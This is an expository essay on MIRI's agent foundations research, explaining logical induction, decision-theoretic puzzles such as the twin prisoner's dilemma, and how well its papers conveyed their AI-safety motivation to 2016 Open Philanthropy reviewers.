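# How the reasons for agent foundations research are passed on

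## What agent foundations is and who has worked on it

Agent foundations is a small branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a future machine far more capable than either. Researchers in agent foundations look for precise, mostly mathematical accounts of what it is to reason, decide and pursue a goal, hoping these will help make advanced AI safe. They mostly write definitions and prove theorems, and seldom train neural networks or measure how chatbots behave.

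The field grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. By its own account, MIRI first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment.

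### Embedded agency, logical uncertainty, deconfusion

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, smaller than it, and made of parts that can change or work against each other. Someone planning her Saturday is such an agent. The planning uses up part of Saturday morning. She can't hold the whole town in her head, so she works from a rough picture of it, and the picture has to include her, because whether she goes running at four depends on how tired she will be by then. She may also work against herself: in the evening she sets the alarm for seven, and in the morning she switches it off. A chess program, by contrast, sits outside its board. No move can damage it, and none of the pieces is a chess program. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, describes embedded agency as one of MIRI's main research priorities since 2014.

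Much of the older mathematics describes the chess program's situation. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model of learning, a predictor receives one bit from its environment each turn and tries to guess the next. The two do not interact in any other way. The predictor considers every computable process as a hypothesis about the environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask what the corresponding model would be for a predictor inside its environment. Only worlds that contain the predictor should then count as hypotheses, and it is unclear which worlds those are or how to weigh them. They also give a physical example in which the boundary between a system and its environment failed. Two engineers, Bird and Layzell, set a genetic algorithm to make an oscillator, and it turned the tracks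 of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but take too much computation to work out. In a sudoku, for example, the printed digits determine every empty square, but a solver who can see them all still doesn't know what goes in the middle. Standard probability theory can't represent this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what she believes, so she would be certain of the middle square as soon as she saw the puzzle. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complex machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. You can know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know where the ball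 will come out. They think nearly all reasoning by a smarter-than-human agent would involve this kind of uncertainty, since working out what a plan or a piece of software will do takes computation. Logical induction, a 2016 result from MIRI, gives a computable way to assign mathematical statements probabilities that improve over time.

MIRI calls the goal of this research "deconfusion", which Soares defines as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides gives 8 = 0. By twenty he was no longer puzzled, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians worked out after 1700. The mathematicians of 1700 had been stuck on the same puzzle, though he was no cleverer than they were. He thinks that words like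 "optimization" are now roughly as poorly understood as infinity was then. On this view, solving a problem in agent foundations is supposed to let the people who build a safe machine understand what they are doing, even if the solution doesn't tell them how to build it.

### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein's paper was MIRI's first technical agenda and is still the obvious source for the list of problems. It covers six topics, and the first four in the table come under the heading "highly reliable agent designs". People in later debates shortened this to HRAD and used it as a name for the core of agent foundations.

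| Topic | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it, and find its goals in that world? | A machine has the goal of making diamond, and its picture of physics changes from atoms to quantum mechanics |
| Decision theory | What makes one available action the best? | An agent plays a game against a perfect copy of itself |
| Logical uncertainty | How should a reasoner with limited time assign probabilities to logical facts? | The ball in the box |
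| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than it, and whose actions it therefore can't work out in advance? | Engineers must vouch for an artificial general running a whole war, where before they had only a drone with fixed rules |
| Error-tolerant design | How do you build an agent that lets people correct it? | A machine shuts down when someone presses a button, and tries neither to cause nor to prevent the press |
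| Value specification | How can a machine learn what people want? | A machine learns from scenes of happy humans and builds puppets that imitate happiness |

Soares and Fallenstein give four tests for choosing these problems. A problem should be tractable now, uncrowded, useful for alignment in particular (and not just for AI in general), and unsafe to hand over to AI systems themselves. They leave out program verification, which they call crucial, because plenty of people already work on it. Tractability and crowding help a small group decide where its effort goes furthest, but they don't make a problem important, so the case for these problems rests mostly on the other two tests. On usefulness for alignment in particular, Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people think decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI theory. They reply that progress on these topics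 might well help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but would make aligned ones markedly easier to design.

Soares and Fallenstein support that reply with an analogy to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the full tree, but it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut without knowing what the shortcut approximates. Soares and Fallenstein want an equivalent of Shannon's tree for intelligence in general. The analogy illustrates well what they mean by understanding a problem, but it is weaker as evidence that theory has to come first, and they acknowledge that application has preceded theory in many cases. They claim only that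 certain theoretical insights should come early when mistakes can kill people.

### A result, a framing and a motivation

To see the difficulty with the copy in the table, suppose two identical, deterministic programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The usual causal argument holds the opponent's move fixed. Defecting then earns 3 instead of 2 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects, so each program should defect. But the two programs will always make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each program gets more points from mutual cooperation.

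One **formal result** in this area, meaning a theorem with a proof, comes from a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, which Soares and Fallenstein cite. It concerns programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. The simplest such program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Against a program that always defects, it finds no such proof, so it defects too and isn't exploited. Against a copy of itself, it may seem unable to find a proof, because each program's cooperation depends on the other's. A theorem of Martin Löb's shows that it can: if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be "these two programs cooperate". If S is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this, so it can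 prove S, and the programs cooperate. Anyone who knows some logic can check this without having an opinion about AI.

The **problem framing** is a way of posing the question that determines what counts as the difficulty and what would count as progress. Soares and Fallenstein use the copies to ask about counterfactuals. To choose well, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each available action, but a deterministic agent will take only one, so it is unclear what the world would be like if it took another. If you change one program's move but not its copy's, you have imagined the same program giving two answers to the same question. If you change both, you need a rule for what else changes, and you have to decide whether it covers the same algorithm in another programming language or a program that matches the first only 98% of the time. They call this the problem of logical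 counterfactuals, and under this framing the theorem of Bárász and colleagues is only a promising lead. A game theorist could instead ask which contracts or repeated encounters would keep cooperation between the same two programs stable, a question for which the copying hardly matters.

The **motivation** is the chain of reasons why the problem matters for AI safety. Soares and Fallenstein argue, roughly, that real agents will deal with others who predict them well but imperfectly, so the perfect copy is only the extreme case of something common. They add that reasoning that ignores logical links between agents may still be good enough to support a smarter-than-human system, so ordinary AI research might never have to fix the flaw. Such a system could act badly in systematic ways even if it were otherwise aligned, so they conclude that somebody should understand the flaw beforehand.

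These steps are not equally strong. It's easy to believe that others will predict AI systems, since anybody who has the program can run it. It is much less obvious that the flaw would persist in a very capable system, which might notice that it kept losing points and change how it makes decisions. Soares and Fallenstein assert that it could, but explain only briefly why. None of these steps follows from the theorem or appears in its proof.

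### Who has done the work

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and published the agenda the next year. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on a different, engineering-heavy line of research, while agent foundations continued. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) credits Scott Garrabrant with regrouping the agenda in 2017 into the four problems that he and Abram Demski then presented as "Embedded Agency". In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would share less of its research by default. MIRI (2024) reported that the agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue their work as independent researchers.

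Very few people worked on agent foundations. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) counts a research team of three at the start of 2015 (Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares) and six at the end of it. In March 2017 there were seven research fellows and assistant fellows, against a goal of about ten, but two of them, Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey, were working on a second agenda, on machine learning. Five research staff joined during 2017, among them Demski and Sam Eisenstat, but others left. That December MIRI (2017) planned to hire around ten more people over two years, mostly software engineers. A year later MIRI (2018) had grown by two, and was hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace" than for engineering. The agent foundations team then stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

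MIRI had 745 donors in 2017, about a hundred for each research fellow it employed that March. Few of these donors can have had the reasons for the work explained to them in person.

Since 2024, no single organisation has been the base for this work. Demski, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), asked readers to support his research through Patreon, a site for small monthly donations. Several former members of the team applied for money through a new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). It got relatively little, according to a comment under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, and researchers kept applying individually. There is also a conference series. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, invited applications for a five-day meeting of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Iliad, the organiser,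 listed decision theory and logical induction among the topics, along with causality and learning theory, so the field now covers more than MIRI's old list. Attendance doesn't measure the size of the field, but a specialist meeting in most branches of computer science would be bigger.

In a group this size, people can pass on their reasons by talking, so they have less need to write them down. MIRI reported that Soares considered the time spent drafting write-ups one of its main mistakes of 2016, and that it would spend less time on papers in 2017. At the end of 2017, when MIRI introduced its view of how the research might lead to good long-term outcomes, it said that much of its thinking "hasn't yet been written up in any detail". Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, told Soares that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would seem "mostly inane" to her. Soares agreed that the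 strategy makes little sense without the concept, and said he had found the concept hard to convey fully.

In the same essay, Soares offers a hopeful precedent for someone who has never met these researchers and is trying to learn from their writing why they chose these problems. Michael Faraday had intuitions about electromagnetism that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell found the mathematics by reading them. But Faraday's intuitions were about something real, and Maxwell could check them against experiments. A newcomer who reads everything on agent foundations and still can't see the point may have missed reasons that were never written down, or the reasons may all be in the writing but not be strong enough.

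## What the logical induction paper proves and what it leaves unsaid

Anna Salamon, whom Nate Soares quotes in his 2018 update, describes MIRI as a group that "got all excited about Logical Induction". Its researchers anxiously checked that the result wasn't dangerous before they released it. She adds that it contained only a moderate amount of maths and no practical engineering. The result is public and complete. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to put sensible probabilities on mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and proves that it works. How much of the excitement can a reader understand from the paper alone?

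### Certainty about the 87,653rd digit of pi

In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. That is sensible for rain and wet streets, but the rule also applies to mathematical statements. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure of B as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument makes her certain that the digit isn't a 7. So she has to start by giving B a probability of 1 or 0, and can't give it 0.1.

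The same thing happens with computer programs. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove the output of any computation that finishes, because a record of the steps amounts to a proof. Logicians call a set of probabilities coherent if it gives every theorem probability 1 and adds up correctly over statements that exclude each other. Coherent probabilities therefore give probability 1 to the correct output of any program that finishes, even if nobody has run it. No computer can produce such probabilities, and *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes them as the final state of knowledge of someone who could think forever.

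The rules of probability theory are also a poor standard for anyone with limited time. A classical defence of them holds that you are irrational if a bookmaker can sell you bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can do this to anyone who doesn't know some logical fact that he does. Even a careful mathematician fails this test, so we can't use it to distinguish her from a careless one.

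One fix is to apply the rule about A and B only after someone has proved that A implies B. That doesn't settle what the probability should be before then. A program could give every sentence probability 0, work through all possible proofs, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but useless to anyone who had to bet on the digit today.

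### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. For every sentence in a formal language there is a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices and has to buy and sell at them, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75% that day. A slow "deductive process" outputs theorems over time. On day n it might output everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

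A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a strategy for buying and selling. It must be efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly.

The continuity condition deals with sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A share is worth a dollar if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. Without the condition, a trader could buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price, so there would be no price at which it did neither. A continuous trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

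The next step is to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. A "world" assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with the theorems published by then and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Let V(n, W) be the trader's net worth on day n in world W: its cash, plus a dollar for each share it holds in a sentence true in W, minus a dollar for each such share it has sold without owning it. The trader exploits the market if V(n, W), over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Roughly, this means the trader can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount.

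Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has spent 5 dollars by then, which is the most it could have lost. Every share it buys afterwards costs 50 cents and is certainly worth a dollar.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost 5 dollars in total. Once the deductive process has published "A or B", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

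A market satisfies the **logical induction criterion** if no efficient trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. This is the old Dutch book test, except that the bookmaker has to find the winning bets in a reasonable amount of time.

### A mispriced digit

Suppose the market prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n, although only a tenth of the digits are 7s. An efficient trader could compute the nth digit and bet on it, because the time needed grows only modestly with n. In their detailed treatment, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits much further out, at positions given by a function that grows so fast that no efficient trader can compute the nth such digit by day n. They also assume that no efficient method picks out a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

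A trader sells one share in a late digit at 30 cents. Nine times in ten it keeps the 30 cents, and one time in ten it pays out a dollar and loses 70 cents. On average it gains 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.20 dollars a share, so after the deductive process has settled 1,000 such sales, the trader is about 200 dollars ahead.

The trader can't simply sell a share every day, though. The late digits take much longer than a day to compute, so unsettled sales pile up. With 1,000 of them open, the trader has taken in 300 dollars. Nothing published so far rules out a world in which all 1,000 digits are 7s, and in that world it owes 1,000 dollars, so the sales are worth −700 dollars. With a million open sales, the figure is −700,000. Such a world is extremely unlikely, but the definition counts every plausible world equally. It could hardly weight them by probability, since the prices are supposed to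 provide the probabilities. The trader's possible losses have no limit, so by the definition it doesn't exploit the market, even though it would get rich.

The trader can solve this by selling one share, waiting until the deductive process has settled that digit, and only then selling another. It never has more than 70 cents at stake on unsettled digits. An early run of 7s may put it a few dollars down, but if a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, its total never falls below some fixed amount and grows without limit. The wait between two sales may be longer than the age of the universe, but the definition sets no deadline. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 30 cents.

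The trader in the published proof has two refinements. To stay efficient, it uses only a limited number of steps to check whether a digit is settled, and treats the sale as open if it gets no answer in time. To stay continuous, it reduces its orders gradually as the price falls. It might sell a full share at 20 cents or more and nothing at 15 cents or less. Traders with narrower margins profit from smaller errors, and traders who buy profit from prices that are too low. Together they force the price of the nth late digit on day n towards 10 cents. After the digit is known, its price goes to 1 dollar or to zero.

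### How the algorithm sets its prices

It isn't obvious that any prices could keep every efficient trader from exploiting the market at once. Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a single trader whose strategy for the day they know. They define an adjustment that takes any set of prices, raises the price of whatever the trader would buy, and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so does the adjustment, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps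 its total gain below a dollar.

The algorithm handles every efficient trader by merging them into one. It lists all pairs of a program and a time limit, which includes each efficient trader at least once. For every whole number b, it then makes a version of each trader with a budget of b dollars, shrinking any order that could take the trader's losses beyond that amount in a plausible world. The kth trader with budget b gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ in the mixture, and more traders join each day. With these weights, the merged trader can never lose more than 2 dollars, so if any single trader could make unlimited gains, the merged trader would too. But the algorithm sets prices so that the merged trader gains less than a dollar in total, which means that no efficient trader exploits the market.

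### What follows, and how slowly

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from reasoning about logical facts. They designed the algorithm around only two of them: a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten more follow from the criterion. Most of the arguments, like the one about digits, describe a flaw in the prices and then a trader who would profit from it forever.

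Prices settle down because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high without end. In the limit they are coherent, and they never settle at 0 for a sentence that the axioms can't refute. A trader with one dollar could buy a share of such a sentence when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and in some plausible world each of them is worth a dollar.

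The most striking result is that a logical inductor can learn to price theorems accurately long before they are proved. Suppose an efficient program generates a list of theorems whose proofs get longer very quickly. The price of the nth theorem on day n still tends to $1, even if the proof won't appear for another billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often made brilliant mathematical claims without rigorous proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it. Logical inductors also learn to price sentences about their own prices accurately. For sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", the price on day n tends to 80 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

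All of this concerns what happens eventually, with no useful bound on when. Suppose a program could tell you, for any provable sentence and any level below 100%, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. You could then take an arbitrary sentence and search at once for a proof and for a level, such as 99%, that the price still falls short of after the stated day. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds, and if it isn't, its price settles somewhere below 100% and the second search succeeds. This would let you decide whether any given sentence is provable, which logicians have known since the 1930s that no method can do.

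The criterion also places no constraint on any particular day. You can set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first billion days, and still have a logical inductor. This is a serious limitation for safety research, because people will rely on a real system on particular days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say the algorithm isn't meant for practical use and can't decide what to think about. You can't ask it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example.

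### Two earlier papers that were hard to combine

Logical induction grew out of two smaller results that MIRI released in April 2016. The first, *Inductive Coherence*, deals with logical relations between statements. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program that keeps revising its probabilities, and they set three requirements. First, the probability of a contradiction must tend to 0. Second, if an efficient program lists sentences each of which provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence at the nth revision must converge. Third, if an efficient program lists trios of sentences, exactly one of which is provably true in each trio, the probabilities in the nth trio at the nth revision must have a sum that tends to 1. The first and third requirements together make the probability of every theorem tend to 1, however long its proof, because a theorem can be put in a trio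 with two contradictions, whose probabilities tend to 0. But none of the requirements concerns frequencies. The probabilities of the ten possible values of a late digit of pi should add up to 1, but nothing in the definition favours 0.1 for each over 0.91 for the 7 and 0.01 for each of the rest.

The second paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), deals with observed patterns. It studies how to predict the results of computations too large to run from the results of smaller ones, when the answers may arrive after any length of time. A standard approach is to average many forecasters and give more weight to those with good records. But suppose a single coin toss decides the next thousand outcomes, and another decides the ten thousand after that. If the first coin lands heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads builds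 up an excellent record from one lucky guess. By the end of the run the average predicts heads with near certainty, though the next toss is fair. The paper's solution is to judge forecasters only on widely spaced predictions that are independent of each other, a precaution much like that of the trader who keeps one sale open at a time. The method guarantees nothing about logical relations.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, a reply to experts who had assessed both papers for a funder, Soares (2016) writes that neither is "particularly compelling on its own". He was interested in the relationship between them. There were simple brute-force methods for respecting logical relations and for learning from frequencies, but to his surprise the two kinds of method seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Someone who read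 only one of the papers would find a modest theorem and could easily miss the problem that made it worth proving. Soares had introduced the two together in a MIRI blog post that April, as two subproblems of logical uncertainty, so the connection was public, but a reader had to know to look for it.

The market makes it easier to see how the two demands fit together. If three sentences exclude each other and their prices add up to $1.20, one trader can profit by selling all three. If a sentence about a late digit costs 30 cents, another trader can profit from that. Neither trader needs to know what the other knows, and both move the same prices.

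### The reasons in the paper and the reasons elsewhere

*Logical Induction* opens with a question from mathematics. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and they ask how much more confident they should have become. The paper then surveys at length what earlier writers wanted from an answer. The main explanation of why this might matter for AI is a single paragraph, nearly seventy pages into a paper of more than 120. It concerns engineers who want guarantees about a system that reasons about computer programs or about its own beliefs. The argument, much like the one Soares and Fallenstein made using Shannon's chess player, is that engineers will find a practical system's shortcuts easier to trust if they know what ideal method those shortcuts approximate.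 The abstract doesn't mention AI, and neither does the abstract of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the shorter version that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a year later.

"Logical Induction" contains the formal result in full, and its list of seventeen properties contains most of the problem framing. It also gives the motivation, but only briefly and in general terms that would apply to almost any good theory of reasoning.

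In his 2016 comments Soares gives a much more specific reason. He writes that one can think of the whole AI problem as a problem of logical uncertainty. Imagine a function f that takes an action and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the AI system takes that action. Acting well means finding an action for which f is large. Even if you knew the laws of physics and the state of the world, you couldn't calculate f, because the calculation would be far too long. You would be uncertain about its value, just as you are uncertain about a late digit of pi. Soares wants a theory of logical uncertainty to search for good values of f, and a decision theory to choose the right f, which is the difficulty that came up with the two identical programs in the prisoner's dilemma. He finds it worrying that nobody knows how to do either correctly, even in principle.

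This makes it much clearer why someone concerned about AI would care about digits of pi, but it also shows how much the theorem doesn't cover. A logical inductor can't direct its effort to the actions that an agent is considering. And if the agent is deterministic, it provably won't take any action except one. For each of the other actions, the limiting price of "the agent takes this action" is 0, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no guarantee that an inductor gives reasonable answers about what would follow if such a sentence were true. They list both gaps as open problems and mention that the second matters for decision-making. A reader could put together part of Soares's reason from that passage, though it appears there as a remaining problem rather than as the purpose of the work.

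Soares's comments also explain things that would be hard to guess from the paper. Although the paper is full of formal logic, he says that advanced AI almost certainly won't work by proving theorems. He and his colleagues at MIRI use logic mainly because it already has good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". They look for problems by trying to design a safe system in theory, given something like a computer the size of Jupiter, and seeing which obstacles they couldn't overcome even then. They don't usually work back from an imagined disaster. Soares calls their approach tugging on loose threads, and says that they choose which thread to tug on by mathematical intuition. Passing on the reasoning behind such intuitions, he says, "turns out to be really difficult".

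He also thinks two beliefs explain most of his disagreement with the funder's technical advisers about what to work on. One is that making smarter-than-human AI safe will be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons. The other is that basic research can change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Neither is a mathematical claim, and someone who doubts both could accept every theorem about logical inductors and still see no reason for a safety organisation to have worked on them.

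Nate Soares goes further in his 2018 update, where he calls the logical induction paper "an artifact witnessing that deconfusion". A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts. Now they could, and this excited him, rather than any single theorem or algorithm in the paper. On this account, the important change was in the researchers' understanding, which is hard for an outsider to assess, and the paper is a by-product. The paper shows that they could state and solve a problem they previously couldn't, but not that solving it brought anyone closer to safe AI.

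In a footnote, Soares apologises for the papers he wrote for academic publication. He says they do "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he used to be confused about and how the result shows that he is now less confused. He blames this partly on the lack of any AI venue that would take a paper of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". Y usually sounds obvious once stated, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. The apology seems too harsh for *Logical Induction*, which devotes many pages to what was puzzling about its subject. It better fits the two earlier papers and a MIRI paper on computer-checked proofs that, as Soares recalled in 2016, "strips out the AI motivation entirely".

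Soares also reports that he repeatedly found "deep misunderstandings" when he talked to people who had read some of the papers and tried to infer his motives from them. He gives no examples or numbers, and the remark was convenient for him because he was defending a decision to put less effort into explaining MIRI's work. Still, he was criticising his own writing, and the thin treatment of AI in *Logical Induction* makes his report easy to believe. He concluded that these readers weren't getting much out of his explanations anyway, though he could equally have concluded that they needed better ones.

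## What expert reviewers made of the papers in 2016

Soares reported "deep misunderstandings" among people who had read MIRI's papers but gave no names or numbers. Expert reviewers did leave a written record in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a funder run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to judge, so it asked experts to write reviews of several results. Some of them also had to explain why MIRI thought the work mattered for AI risk. This is the closest thing there is to a test of whether readers can learn from the papers why the research was done.

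### Five results and two kinds of reviewer

MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all of them in HRAD. Four dealt with logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called "Optimal Predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about theorem provers, programs that construct and check mathematical proofs. It showed how a prover could, within limits, rely on proofs about systems much like itself.

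Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, all AI researchers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked with its staff many times. At the end, the advisers and the staff responsible for the grant met for a day to compare impressions.

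The external reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan to MIRI in an email that Soares later published. The professors who served as external reviewers would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding how to reason with limited powers of deduction, leaving AI risk aside. Only the advisers had to consider whether the research made advanced AI safer. The professors' reviews are therefore evidence about how well the papers conveyed their results and their framing of the problems, while evidence about the motivation has to come from the advisers. The advisers already knew a good deal about AI safety, so a newcomer would probably find any gap in the papers harder to fill than they did.

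The choice of papers limits what we can conclude from the review. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour papers by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether the next person MIRI hired would do valuable work. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped to write. Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result, because their interest lay in how they were related, but Open Philanthropy collected separate reviews of them. The five papers didn't include one on game theory that Soares had listed and expected to impress the external reviewers most.

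Open Philanthropy also had no control group. It could have given some reviewers only the papers and others the papers plus an afternoon with the people who wrote them, then compared the two groups. Without this comparison, it's hard to tell a weak paper from a good one whose importance isn't clear from the text.

### What the readers understood

The clearest evidence is Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which contains nine reviews. The external reviewers had little trouble with the formal results and could summarise them. One read the proofs in *Asymptotic Convergence* closely enough to find several gaps, and another thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive that paper's main results "in a day or two".

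The reviewers had more trouble with the framing. One of the three requirements in *Inductive Coherence* concerns lists of sentences in which each implies the next, and a reviewer asked why anyone should care about such lists. The same reviewer complained that the algorithm is hopeless in practice because its running time grows doubly exponentially. Soares replied that to him "doubly exponential" mostly meant "computable", which was progress because the existing ideal methods can't run on any computer. The reviewer had looked at two or three other MIRI papers, though not carefully, and had much the same reaction: "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was still quite enthusiastic about the general area.

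One reviewer misunderstood *Asymptotic Convergence* in a similar way. The reviewer asked why the paper didn't use the standard method of giving more weight to forecasters with good records, although the purpose of the paper's coin-toss example is to show that this method fails. The reviewer also found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the original question was about having too little of it. That is a reasonable complaint about a practical algorithm, but MIRI wasn't trying to produce one. The reviewer had read the paper as a contribution to online learning, an established field, and judged it by what counts as progress there.

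Open Philanthropy asked its advisers, on a form, how MIRI thought the paper's questions related to risks from advanced AI. It published only four of these reviews, from at most three people, because one adviser didn't give permission.

The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* left that question unanswered, explaining in the next answer that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post about it directly addressed the connection to safety, and that working it out would take a fair amount of extrapolation. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* was "not entirely sure what obstacles MIRI has in mind" and offered to "speculate on reasons why MIRI cares about logical uncertainty". One guess was that an AI able to rewrite itself would eventually adopt whatever theory of limited reasoning was correct, so it would be safer to build it that way from the start. Another was that an AI might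 have goals defined in terms of atoms and then discover that atoms aren't fundamental. A third was that the work might help with reasoning about unfamiliar or hypothetical situations.

Soares found the first guess plausible but low on his list of concerns. He more or less agreed with the other two, but thought they missed the core of why he cared about these problems in particular, and he described the whole AI problem as one of logical uncertainty. The adviser had also suggested that people are likely to make systems safer if they understand them better in theory, and Soares confirmed that this was close to his main reason. The adviser had therefore worked out the general motivation without help, but missed the more specific one.

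The same review includes a reason for the research that the adviser got from a discussion with other reviewers, not from the paper. If an AI considers a wide enough range of possible models of the world, one of them may be correct. Its remaining mistakes then come from having too little data or computing power to use that model well, and a theory of logical uncertainty might help the AI estimate how large those mistakes are. The adviser still had doubts, and preferred to assume that the AI's models would be wrong in some way and to make the AI robust to that.

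Both advisers who reviewed the theorem-prover paper explained MIRI's motivation, but they relied on what they already knew. One noted that the paper has only "brief allusions" to safety, then described a concern that MIRI "often raises". Soares thought this description was about right, though he would have emphasized different points. He thought the other adviser had slightly misunderstood him by assuming that MIRI expected practical AI systems to resemble theorem provers.

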